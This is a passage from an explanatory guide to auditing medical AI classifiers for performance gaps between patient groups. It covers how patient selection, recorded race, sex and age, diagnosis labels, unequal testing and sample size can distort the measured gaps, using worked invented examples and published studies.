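| Sensitivity in the target population | 74% | 74% | 0 points |

Each sensitivity is an average of 95% for severe cases and 60% for mild cases, weighted by their shares. For group B at the clinic, that is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. The model seems to work better for group B only because that group's mild cases, which the model misses more often, rarely reach the clinic. If the clinic planned to use the model only on its own patients, the 10.5-point gap would be the right measure of the difference between the groups.

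Selection can also reverse a gap. Suppose the model finds 90% of severe cases and 45% of mild ones in group B, both lower than in group A. Its sensitivity for group B would be 63% in the target population, 11 points below group A's, but 81% at the clinic, 3.5 points above group A's.

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) uses the term "prediction error modifier" for a characteristic associated with larger or smaller errors by a given model. Severity is one such modifier here. Age, race and gender may be others, but auditors who match a cohort on those three have accounted for only three of the possible modifiers. Which others matter depends on the model and the performance measure. For the false positive rate, for example, the important one may be whether patients without the disease have another illness that resembles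 it.

### How patients enter a cohort

A hospital's records contain only people who reached the hospital. In many health systems a family doctor must decide that a patient is ill enough to refer, and that decision can differ between groups. Insurance affects who comes and when, because people who would have to pay for a visit may wait until their symptoms are severe. Distance also matters, and Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, point out that a sample from large city hospitals might leave out people in remote areas.

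Auditors can't treat two hospital cohorts as interchangeable just because their ages and sexes match. *Apples-to-Apples* (Badawy, Elhariry and colleagues, 2025) compared two public collections of hospital chest X-rays, CheXpert from Stanford and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health. The share of X-rays labelled with oedema, a build-up of fluid, differed by 21.7 percentage points. Adjusting the collections to the same mix of ages and sexes reduced the difference to 14.8 points. For an enlarged heart, the difference fell from 9.5 to 6.6 points. Across all labels, age and sex accounted for roughly 25% to 40% of the differences. The rest could come from who gets an X-ray at each institution or from how each collection assigned its labels, and the adjustment can't separate the two.

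Research cohorts are filtered further because people must agree to take part. UK Biobank, the source of the diabetes data that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used, recruited only about one in 20 of the people it invited. Those who joined were less likely to smoke and had lower death rates than other British people of the same age. Performance gaps measured in UK Biobank may still be close to correct if volunteering depends on health in the same way in every group, because sensitivity may then be off by a similar amount in each. The gaps change more when, for instance, only the healthiest members of one group volunteer but a broader range of another group does.

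Researchers also exclude people on purpose. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) reviewed the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Most of the studies were observational, with small, homogeneous cohorts that often left out vulnerable people. According to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a third of radiology trials and 42% of cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women, almost all excluded children, and many left out people who didn't speak English. One commentator told AuntMinnie that "those patients still show up in your emergency department." The percentages probably come from few trials, since Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial.

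An audit can also lose patients who are already in the records. If the classifier needs a scan, auditors may have to leave out everyone who didn't get one. If doctors order scans mainly for patients who look seriously ill, the remaining patients will be sicker than the clinic's patients as a whole. Alderman and colleagues give the example of people in poverty, who may be less able to afford travel to appointments and so have more gaps in their records. An audit that uses only complete records would then leave out a larger share of these patients than of others.

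### Standardising results to the target population

If auditors know how their cohort differs from the target population, they can correct for it. Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighted estimates of performance for this purpose. The simplest version is standardisation. Auditors divide each group into strata, such as mild and severe cases, measure performance in each stratum, and average the results using the target population's proportions:

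standardised sensitivity = Σ (stratum's share of the group's ill people in the target population × sensitivity in that stratum of the cohort)

In the clinic example, this gives 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74% for both groups, and the gap disappears.

Auditors get the same answer by weighting individual patients. Each patient's weight is their stratum's share of the target population divided by its share of the cohort. In group B, a severe case counts as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 patients and a mild case as 0.6/0.2 = 3. The model found 152 of the 160 severe cases and 24 of the 40 mild ones, which become 76 and 72 after weighting, for a total of 148 out of 200, or 74%.

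A gap may well remain after standardisation. If 60% of group B's cases in the target population were severe, compared with 40% of group A's, group B's standardised sensitivity would be 81%, 7 points above group A's. Patients in the target population would experience that gap, even though the model's sensitivity is the same in both groups for equally severe cases.

The target population's proportions are hard to find. The figure of 40% describes all ill people whose doctors suspect the disease, including many who never see a specialist and may never get a diagnosis. Steingrimsson and colleagues describe a method that needs no diagnoses from the target population, only characteristics such as age, symptoms or test results. Auditors pool their cohort with a sample from the target population and use these characteristics to estimate each patient's odds of belonging to the target sample rather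 than the cohort. They then weight each cohort patient by those odds, so that patients of a type that is rare in the cohort but common in the target population count for more.

Steingrimsson and colleagues derive the weighting for mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The same weights can produce a weighted confusion table for each group, from which the group's sensitivity can be calculated. The method does not require a good model. In their example, the model's errors are larger in people with high values of a single characteristic. When such people are more common in the target population than in the cohort, the unweighted error understates the model's error in the target population, even if the characteristic relates to the outcome in the same way in both.

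### When standardisation fails

Standardisation works when the auditors have measured the relevant variables, the cohort includes every stratum, and performance within each stratum carries over to the target population.

If the clinic hadn't recorded severity, its auditors might have standardised by age instead. If each group had the same age distribution at the clinic as in the target population, every weight would equal 1, and the false gap of 10.5 points would remain after the adjustment. Standardising by severity also removes only part of the distortion if the categories are too broad. For example, "mild" might cover both patients with barely visible signs and patients just short of severe, and the clinic may see a larger share of the latter than the target population contains.

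A stratum missing from the cohort can't be weighted up, because it has no results to weight. Children are a common example. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, from Cincinnati Children's, describes a 2026 analysis of more than 200 public collections of medical images. A third of the images had no information on age. Of the 512,608 that did, only 6,026 (1.2%) were of children. Using results from adults instead is risky. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* reports that chest X-ray models trained on adults had higher false positive rates in younger children.

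A stratum with very few patients is nearly as bad as an empty one. If group B's 200 ill patients at the clinic included only four mild cases, each would have to represent 15% of all ill people in group B. If the model missed one more of those four, the group's standardised sensitivity would fall by 15 percentage points.

The assumption that performance within a stratum carries over to the target population is the hardest to check. The mild cases that family doctors refer may be those with the clearest signs, and the model may do worse on mild cases who stay at home. If it found only 50% of group B's mild cases in the target population, rather than the 60% it found at the clinic, group B's true sensitivity would be 68%, not 74%. A difference in scanners between the clinic and other hospitals could also change the results for patients who are otherwise alike. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency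 in AI-based radiology software*, a review of products approved in Japan, mentions a system for finding lung nodules whose sensitivity ranged from 65% on GE equipment to 69% on Canon. Its false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers.

Steingrimsson's method relies on a related assumption, that patients with the same measured characteristics have the same risk of disease in the cohort and the target population. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) calls this assumption untestable when diagnoses in the target population are unknown, and gives a way to check how much the results depend on it. The "sensitivity" in the title refers to this dependence, not to the share of cases found. When the diagnosis is ill or not ill, analysts can multiply the odds of disease for every type of patient by the same factor and recalculate the model's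 performance. With a factor of 2, a type of patient with a 10% risk in the cohort, or odds of 1:9, would have odds of 2:9 in the target population, a risk of 18%. Analysts choose the range of factors based on how common the disease could plausibly be in the target population.

Auditors can do the same with the invented clinic. If they think the model finds between 50% and 60% of group B's mild cases outside the clinic, they can report a sensitivity between 68% and 74%. With group A's sensitivity held at 74%, the gap is between 0 and 6 percentage points. This range is less precise than a single number, but a hospital can see from it which assumption to investigate.

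### How often studies describe their patients

All of this requires information about the patients, and studies of commercial products often leave out even their demographics. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (September 2026) announced that only 77 of 545 studies of commercial radiology AI gave both patient demographics and results for demographic groups. The figure comes from a review published that June, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026). Only 392 of the studies reported demographic data, though the announcement could give the impression that all 545 did. Many of the 392 gave only the numbers of women and men.

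| | Studies considered | Gave the number of patients in each group | Also gave results for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 453 | 366 (81%) | 59 (13%) |
| Age | 545 | 79 (14%) | 40 (7%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 545 | 45 (8%) | 8 (1%) |
| Any of the three | 545 | 392 (72%) | 77 (14%) |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies on topics such as breast or prostate imaging. Twelve of the 45 studies that described race or ethnicity acknowledged that their patients came mainly from one group. For age, another 27 studies gave results by age group without reporting how many patients were in each group.

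Walston and colleagues use simple arithmetic to show that a product with high overall sensitivity could still miss many cases in one group. Across studies of one chest X-ray product, average sensitivity was 84%, and women made up 47% of patients on average. If the product had caught every ill man, its sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66%. If a group makes up 14% of ill patients, a product could miss every case in that group and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%. These are extreme possibilities, and nothing suggests that the chest X-ray product performs this badly, but overall sensitivity alone can't rule them out.

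Walston and colleagues estimate that the odds of a study reporting results by group rose by 3.9% with each year of publication, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.1% fall to a 12.7% rise. The interval includes no change, but at its upper end the odds would more than triple in a decade, so it only weakly supports the university's announcement that such reporting had not become more common. Studies did become somewhat more likely to describe their patients' demographics. Funding from the manufacturer made no detectable difference to whether a study gave results by group.

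The review also can't show whether reporting has improved since November 2024, when its literature search ended. A single author did the search and recorded the data, which makes mistakes and selection bias harder to catch. Still, the review's findings are consistent with those of the *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, in which none of the products came with performance figures by age, sex or ethnicity.

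Even the 77 studies with both kinds of information may not show whether their gaps would appear in other cohorts. Walston and colleagues counted how many studies reported sex, age and race or ethnicity, but not how many gave the severity of disease in each group or explained how patients reached the hospital.

### What STANDING Together asks for

The most detailed guidance on describing health data comes from STANDING Together, an international project on data diversity and bias. Alderman and colleagues set out its 29 recommendations, 18 for dataset creators and 11 for dataset users. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, clinicians, computer scientists and regulators. Of these, 194 voted in the first round on draft items, and a meeting of 26 people settled the final list.

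Creators of a dataset should explain where the data came from and how they selected patients. They should list the groups in the dataset and name any expected groups that are missing, with the reasons if they know them. They should also report how many people are recorded as "unknown" or "other" for attributes such as ethnicity, and whether some groups have more missing data than others. Finally, they should report whether the way they collected data excluded people, for instance by offering questionnaires in only some languages.

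Users of the data, including auditors, should identify in advance the groups that may be at risk of worse performance or harm, and report results for each with a measure of uncertainty. They should also look for performance gaps in groups they hadn't identified. The recommendations ask them to show that their data suitably represent the "intended use population", the target population as the manufacturer defines it, and to report any under-represented groups. If the data came from a clinical trial, for example, users should explain how the trial's entry rules might affect the results. Where performance differs between groups or is uncertain, they should describe the risk to patients and plan how to reduce it.

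For the invented clinic, this would mean reporting that patients arrive by referral, that few of group B's mild cases are referred, and that the manufacturer intends the model for people who never see a specialist. A reader could then see that the gap of 10.5 points might not exist in the target population. To calculate the corrected gap, they would also need the model's results by severity within each group and the mix of severity outside the clinic. The recommendations don't specifically include either, or limit how far a cohort may differ from its target population. Alderman and colleagues intend them to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist. A team could therefore follow every item and still have an unrepresentative cohort, though readers would be more likely to notice.

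## How group membership and diagnosis are recorded

An audit can report the wrong gap between groups even if the cohort represents its target population perfectly. Audits usually take group membership and diagnoses from records that hospital staff made for treatment or billing. Errors in the recorded group or diagnosis can create a gap, hide one or reverse it.

### Who decides a patient's race

Patients may state their race on a form, a receptionist may judge it by looking at them, or an analyst may infer it later from a name and address. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, a checklist for reviewers, notes that self-reported race and race as categorised by others mean different things. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, call self-report the gold standard for racial and ethnic identity. They add that administrative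 forms may offer too few options for a true self-report, and that someone other than the patient may have filled them in.

Random mistakes in recording group membership usually shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of ill patients in group A and 70% in group B. If 10% of the ill patients recorded as A really belong to B, and 20% of those recorded as B belong to A, the apparent sensitivities are 88% and 74%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 14. Mistakes that are more common among patients the model misses can make the gap look larger or smaller.

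Analysts also need a rule for patients with more than one racial or ethnic identity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) put anyone who identified as Black in the Black group. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (2019), a study of admissions at Stanford, counted anyone with a recorded Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic, whatever their race. A patient who is both Black and Hispanic would be counted as Black in the first study and Hispanic in the second.

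### Sex, gender and age

Many hospital databases have one field with the values male and female. The Stanford study called this attribute gender, but such a field may hold the sex registered at birth, the sex on an insurance card or the gender a patient gave at reception. Results based on this field apply to recorded sex, so they can't show how the model performs for transgender or non-binary patients, because the field doesn't identify them.

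The distinction also matters when explaining a gap. Average differences in body size between the sexes could affect a scan regardless of the patient's gender, whereas a doctor who takes women's symptoms less seriously is responding to the patient's perceived gender.

Age is easier to record, but auditors usually group it into bands, and a wide band can hide poor performance at one end. If a model detects 81 of 90 ill patients aged 65 to 84 and 5 of 10 aged 85 or over, its sensitivity for everyone aged 65 or over is 86%, even though it misses half of the ill patients in the oldest group.

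### Patients recorded as "other" or "unknown"

"Other" means that a patient's answer didn't fit the listed categories, while "unknown" means that the record has no usable answer. Analysts often combine them. MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, records them separately. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports that 14.0% of the 573 "other" patients died in hospital, compared with 20.3% of the 2,186 whose race was unknown. The study put both into a larger "other" group of 4,129 patients, so patients of unknown race made up more than half of that group.

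The Stanford study also found a higher death rate among patients of unknown race. One plausible reason is that very ill people are less able to answer questions when they arrive. An audit that drops these patients may therefore lose some of its sickest patients.

*A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) left Native American patients out of its results by race because there were too few of them, and left out the "other" category because it was too vague. Both are sensible reasons not to publish an unreliable estimate, but readers can't tell from the results how the model works for those patients.

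### What merging the codes loses

Auditors who combine cohorts need codes that all the cohorts share, and each conversion can only discard detail. *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2024) used emergency-department data from Boston and Singapore and gave each city its own racial groups. The table shows what would remain if an auditor forced these and other cohorts into common codes:

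| Attribute | Codes in one dataset | Codes in another | Distinctions left after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Boston: Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, other | Singapore: Chinese, Indian, Malay, other | Roughly, Asian and other |
| Age | Stanford: 18–29, 30–44, 45–64, 65–89 | AD-CARE: under 65, 65–74, 75–84, 85 or over | Under 65, and 65 or over |
| No usable race | MIMIC-III: "other" and "unknown" separate | eICU, another intensive-care database: one joint category | "Other or unknown" |

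The merged racial groups, "Asian" and "other", would be nearly useless. Almost everyone in Singapore would be Asian, and Black, Hispanic and White patients in Boston would all be "other". A gap between the two groups would mostly reflect differences between the cities.

*Information Loss in Harmonizing Granular Race and Ethnicity Data* (Wang, Grossetta Nardini and colleagues, 2020) describes a cohort of 1,211 adults in Barbados, Puerto Rico, Trinidad and Tobago, and the US Virgin Islands. Participants could choose any combination of categories, including "Caribbean" and "East Indian", but American research funders require results in a short list of federal categories. Converting the answers put 338 participants (28%) into "more than one race", of whom 216 had chosen several categories and 122 had chosen only "mixed or multiracial". The conversion gave people who had described themselves as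 Black and Asian the same code as people who had described themselves as White and Hispanic.

Auditors can limit the detail lost in merging categories across cohorts by keeping the original codes and first reporting each cohort's results by those codes. If the cohorts recorded exact ages, auditors can still group patients into the same age bands. But if a form didn't offer a particular race or gender option, later analysis can't recover which patients would have chosen it.

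### How much broad racial categories hide

A correct code may still be too broad. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) compared four broad racial groups with 26 narrower groups inside them, using data from 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients there report their own race and can choose a broad category, such as "Asian", or a narrower one, such as "Asian – Chinese".

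They tested two established bedside scores and three models trained on the hospital's data. The outcomes were admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. They assessed the trained models with four performance measures for each outcome, giving 12 combinations. In nine of these, performance varied more between the narrow groups within a broad group than between the four broad groups, sometimes more than twice as much. For instance, on a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, performance was significantly worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes.

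Small groups give noisier results, which could have exaggerated the variation between the narrow groups. The team therefore reduced the broad groups to a similar average size and repeated the comparison. The same nine combinations still showed more variation within broad groups, though the estimates were less certain. Part of the variation reflects how often each outcome occurred, since error rates varied with outcome frequency across the 26 groups. AUROC did not vary with outcome frequency, and it also differed significantly within several broad groups.

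The narrow categories were incomplete because 92% of White patients and 83% of Black patients gave only the broad category. The team treated each of these sets as a separate group, so a Brazilian patient who ticked only "White" was not counted in the Brazilian group. The data also come from a single emergency department in Boston, and the groups with poor results there may do well elsewhere. The finding still weakens any claim of equal performance based on broad categories, because results can be similar for Asian and White patients but differ widely between Chinese and Korean patients.

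### Inferring race from names and addresses

When a database doesn't record race, American analysts often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method combines census figures on surnames with the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each of six racial and ethnic groups. Wastvedt and colleagues cite AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for identifying Hispanic, White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander people, 0.77 for multiracial people, and 0.61, not far above chance, for American Indian or Alaska Native people.

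Good average accuracy doesn't guarantee a good estimate of a gap between groups. Suppose the invented classifier's auditors know only whether each patient lives in North or South. Each district has 100 ill patients, and the classifier detects 90 of them in North and 70 in South. Group A makes up 80% of the ill patients in North and 30% in South, and the rest belong to group B.

If the auditors assign everyone to the larger group in their district, sensitivity is 90% for A and 70% for B, a gap of 20 points. If they instead count each patient as partly A and partly B, according to the probabilities, the figures are 85% and 74%, a gap of 10 points. Neither is reliable, because the auditors don't know which patients in each district the model missed. All 40 could belong to group B, or all 40 to group A:

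| Share of ill patients in group A | Possible sensitivity, A | Possible sensitivity, B | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in North, 30% in South | 64–100% | 56–100% | From 36 points in B's favour to 44 in A's |
| 95% in North, 5% in South | 85–95% | 65–75% | 10 to 30 points in A's favour |

The districts in the bottom row are more segregated, so address is a better guide to race, and the auditors can be sure that the model works better for group A. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that inferred race generally can't determine a gap exactly, and show how to calculate the full range of gaps consistent with the data. A wide range is a reason for auditors not to draw a conclusion, but if the range excludes zero, they can establish that there is a gap without further assumptions, apart from ruling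 out chance. Real ranges would be wider than those in the table, because a census gives the racial make-up of all residents, not of those who are ill. For calibration, *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) derives an upper limit on a model's error in the true groups. This limit is lower when the proxy or the model is more accurate.

Much of this work began in lending, where American law bars lenders from recording race for most loans other than mortgages. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) examined racial gaps in mortgage data using only location as a proxy for race. According to Kallus and colleagues, two earlier mortgage studies found that using inferred race tends to overstate the true disparity, so auditors can't assume that errors in inferred race only shrink a gap.

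Assumptions can narrow the range. Wastvedt and colleagues show that the probability-weighted estimate of sensitivity is right if the probabilities are correct on average both among the cases the model finds and among those it misses. Auditors can then vary the assumed error and see how much the estimate changes. The team did this for a model that predicts an osteoporosis diagnosis in women on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. When they assumed that errors in inferred race were large but unrelated to the model's errors, some differences in the false positive rate remained. When they assumed that the two were fully correlated and the group proportions were off by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped.

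The team thinks errors in the race proxy are probably unrelated to osteoporosis, because it sees no reason why the disease would be linked to having an unusual surname for one's group or living among people of other races. That is plausible for the disease itself, but the model predicts a recorded diagnosis. Where people live can affect their income and access to bone scans, and therefore whether they are diagnosed. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes proxy errors that follow geography and social class, and recommends using tests based on proxy race to identify possible problems, not as definitive measures of discrimination.

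### What counts as the true diagnosis

Auditors can't observe disease directly, so they count how often the model agrees with the reference standard. If the reference standard is wrong about a patient, they count a correct diagnosis by the model as an error.

The problem is harder to see when the model and the reference standard share an error. AD-CARE can use memory tests, and the doctors who made the reference diagnoses presumably used them too. If a memory test makes people with little schooling seem more impaired than they are, the doctors and the system may both diagnose Alzheimer's disease in a healthy person, and the audit would count that diagnosis as correct.

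Large imaging collections often lack doctors' diagnoses recorded as structured data. For CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, software extracted labels from radiologists' written reports. Such software can misread a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumonia", and a radiologist may not mention a finding that is already known. Researchers disagree about how much such labels contributed to the gaps reported for chest X-ray models.

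Extraction errors can create a gap in apparent sensitivity between groups even if they are equally common in every group. Suppose the software labels 2% of healthy patients as ill and makes no other mistakes, and the model has a true sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. In a group where 10% of patients have the disease, 1,000 patients produce 100 correct positive labels and 18 false ones, and apparent sensitivity is 69%. In a group where 2% have it, 1,000 patients produce 20 correct positive labels and about 20 false ones, and apparent sensitivity is 45%. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the difference in disease frequency.

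### When one group's disease goes unrecorded

Missing diagnoses can make a model look better for the group that doctors serve worse. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and the model finds 80% of the ill patients in both. Group A's records are complete, but group B's lack a diagnosis for 30 of the 100 ill patients, so the audit counts those 30 as healthy.

| | Group A, complete records | Group B, model flags half of the unrecorded cases | Group B, missing records unrelated to the model |
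|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Recorded cases flagged | 80 | 65 | 56 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 93% | 80% |
| Flagged without a recorded diagnosis | 90 of 900 | 105 of 930 | 114 of 930 |
| Apparent false positive rate | 10% | 11% | 12% |

In the middle column, the unrecorded cases are harder for both the model and the doctors to detect, perhaps because the symptoms are mild. The model detects only 15 of these 30 cases, but 65 of the 70 with a recorded diagnosis. Group B's apparent sensitivity therefore rises to 93%, 13 points above group A's. A model trained on the same doctors' diagnoses is especially likely to miss the same patients.

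In the last column, doctors missed cases regardless of how easily the model could detect them. The model flags 24 of the 30 unrecorded cases, its usual 80%, so apparent sensitivity stays correct. But those 24 people count as false alarms, so the apparent false positive rate rises from 10% to 12%. An auditor might raise the threshold for group B to reduce these false alarms, and the model would then miss more people whom doctors had already missed.

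The same mechanism can hide a real gap in sensitivity. If the model found only 70 of group B's 100 cases, including 14 of the 30 unrecorded ones, it would have found 56 of the 70 recorded cases. Apparent sensitivity would be 80%, the same as in group A.

Knowing how many cases are unrecorded helps only a little. If a model flagged 65 of 70 recorded cases and another 30 were unrecorded, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 65% to 95%, depending on how many of the 30 it flagged.

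### Unequal access to the confirming test

Many diagnoses go unrecorded because nobody ordered the test that would confirm them. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, note that researchers often label untested patients as negative, for example in models that predict sepsis. They use "disparate censorship" for a difference in testing rates between groups, and "undertesting" for such a difference between patients at the same risk. A group can be undertested even if it is tested at the same rate as another group, if its patients are sicker and should have had more tests. They cite lower rates of colon cancer screening among Black patients and biases in heart examinations for women as examples of unequal testing.

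Admission decisions can create a related difference. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* estimates that the risk of death at which patients in its data were admitted to hospital was 0.8% for Asian patients and 0.3% for Black and White patients. If a confirming test is available only in hospital, Asian patients would have to be sicker to get it.

Chang and colleagues studied how training on such labels affects a model. Undertesting one group causes no gap in how well the model ranks patients if the groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same risks, but it can cause one if the groups differ. The model may then underestimate risk in the undertested group, and doctors who follow its scores will test that group even less.

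In an audit, the resulting error is called verification bias. Suppose the model flags 170 of 1,000 patients in each group, 80 of them ill, and 20 of the 830 unflagged patients are also ill. Every flagged patient gets the confirming test. Doctors also test half of the unflagged patients in group A, but only a tenth in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged patients tested | 415 of 830 | 83 of 830 |
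| Cases found among them | 10 | 2 |
| Sensitivity from confirmed cases | 80 of 90 (89%) | 80 of 82 (98%) |
| Estimated cases among all unflagged patients | 20 | 20 |
| Corrected sensitivity | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Less testing again makes the model look better for group B, because fewer of the model's misses are found. Excluding untested patients doesn't help, since they aren't among the confirmed cases anyway. The bottom two rows use a correction published by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes in 1983. Within each group, auditors calculate the share of tested patients who are ill, separately for flagged and unflagged patients, and apply each share to all patients with that model result. In group B, 2 of 83 tested unflagged patients were ill, which implies that 20 of all 830 unflagged patients were ill.

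The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that tested and untested patients with the same model result are equally likely to be ill, but doctors usually test the patients who worry them most. If the 83 tested patients in group B had included 6 of the 20 ill patients, the correction would estimate 60 missed cases and a sensitivity of 57%, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected figure. Auditors can apply the correction separately by symptoms or age, but this accounts only for the part of the doctors' judgement that was recorded.

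### Cost as a proxy for illness

A label may also measure something other than illness. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for a programme offering extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm was not diagnostic, but its label was a proxy, a convenient measure that stands in for the one of interest. It used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme.

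The team compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest that less was spent on equally ill Black patients because of barriers such as poverty, distrust and discrimination.

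Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which are not available to an algorithm in advance. When the team trained new models, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black if the label was total cost and 26.7% Black if it was chronic conditions. The choice of label therefore still had a large effect, but a smaller one than in the simulation.

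An audit that used cost as its reference standard would have found almost no problem. Chronic conditions are an imperfect standard too, because patients need access to a doctor to be diagnosed. If Black patients' conditions were more often unrecorded, the true difference in illness was larger than the recorded difference of one condition. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar control at the same score, and these measurements don't depend on a doctor recording a diagnosis.

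### Ways to check a diagnosis

Auditors can ask specialists to re-read a sample of scans or notes without seeing the model's score, the original diagnosis or the patient's recorded group. Blinding stops the readers from deferring to earlier verdicts. Re-reading is good at catching extraction errors and overlooked findings, but it can't reveal a disease that is missing from the record because nobody ordered a test. Specialists may also share the original doctors' mistaken ideas about what the disease looks like in a particular group.

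Giving the same test to a random subsample of each group removes the doctors' choice of whom to test. The panel in the invented volunteer study also removes this choice by examining everyone, although the volunteers may differ from hospital patients. When missed cases are rare, the subsample must be large to give a precise estimate. In the middle column of the missed-diagnosis example, 825 patients in group B have neither a flag nor a recorded diagnosis, and 15 of them are ill. If auditors tested all the flagged patients and a random 200 of these 825, they would expect to find about four cases among the 200, which gives a sensitivity of 79%. If they happened to find two cases, the estimate would be 86%, and if they found six, it would be 73%.

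Some patients will refuse testing, and a biopsy may be unethical for someone with no symptoms. If those who refuse differ in risk from those who accept, the tested subsample is no longer random. The test may also detect the disease less reliably in one group than in another, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. The labels would then have unequal errors across groups even if every patient were tested.

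Auditors can judge who had the disease at lower cost by looking up who was diagnosed with it or died of it over the next year or two. This works best for diseases that get worse without treatment. A long follow-up period counts people who fell ill after the model's prediction, while a short one misses cases that develop slowly. People with poor access to care may also be diagnosed later, or at a hospital that doesn't share its records. Death registers cover more of these people, but they include only fatal cases and depend on the cause of death a doctor recorded.

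## How many patients each group needs

Even with representative patients and accurate records, an audit can include too few people from a group to measure how well the model works for them. Only people with the disease count towards sensitivity, so adding 10,000 healthy patients to the group would not make the sensitivity estimate more precise. If the model finds 32 of a group's 40 ill patients, the observed sensitivity is 80%. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2/40) = 0.063, or 6.3 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 68% to 92%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples.

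This formula is least reliable for small groups and for sensitivities near 0% or 100%. If a model found all 10 of a group's ill patients, for example, the formula would give a standard error of zero. Wilson's method, a common alternative, avoids this problem and gives an interval of 65% to 90% for 32 out of 40.

For a gap between two groups, the chance errors of both groups matter:

standard error of the gap = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂)

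Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sensitivities, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of ill patients. For the invented audit by sex, this gives:

| Cohort | Ill women and ill men | Gap in sensitivity | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50 and 50 | 20 points | 5 to 35 points |
| Hospital B | 40 and 40 | 10 points | −7 to 27 points |
| Volunteer study | 30 and 30 | 0 points | −15 to 15 points |

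All three cohorts' intervals include a gap of 10 points, so the cohorts could share the same true gap even though they seemed to disagree. Hospital A's data give a much more precise estimate of the gap in false positive rates, because 450 women and 450 men there are healthy. That gap is 4 points, with an interval from about 0 to 8 points.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2024), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, rearrange the standard error to find how many patients an interval of a chosen width requires:

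patients needed = s(1 − s) / [prevalence × (width/3.92)²]

To estimate a sensitivity of 80% with a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, a group needs about 246 ill patients, which means about 2,460 patients in total if the prevalence is 10%. Calibration required even larger samples in Whittle and colleagues' worked examples, so an audit that also compares calibration will usually need more patients. Riley (2024) says in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many studies testing a model on new data are too small to give reliable answers. Dividing their patients into groups makes the samples smaller still.

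### Planning to detect a gap

Auditors who want to test for a gap must also consider power, the probability that the test detects a gap of a given size if it exists. Singh and colleagues give this formula for the total number of patients in two groups:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [σ₁²/p + σ₂²/(1 − p)] / (τ − t)²

The auditors choose τ, the gap they want to be able to detect, and t, the largest gap they would tolerate, which can be zero. The share of patients in group 1 is p. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. For sensitivity, σ² is s(1 − s) divided by the prevalence of the disease in the group, so a rarer disease requires more patients.

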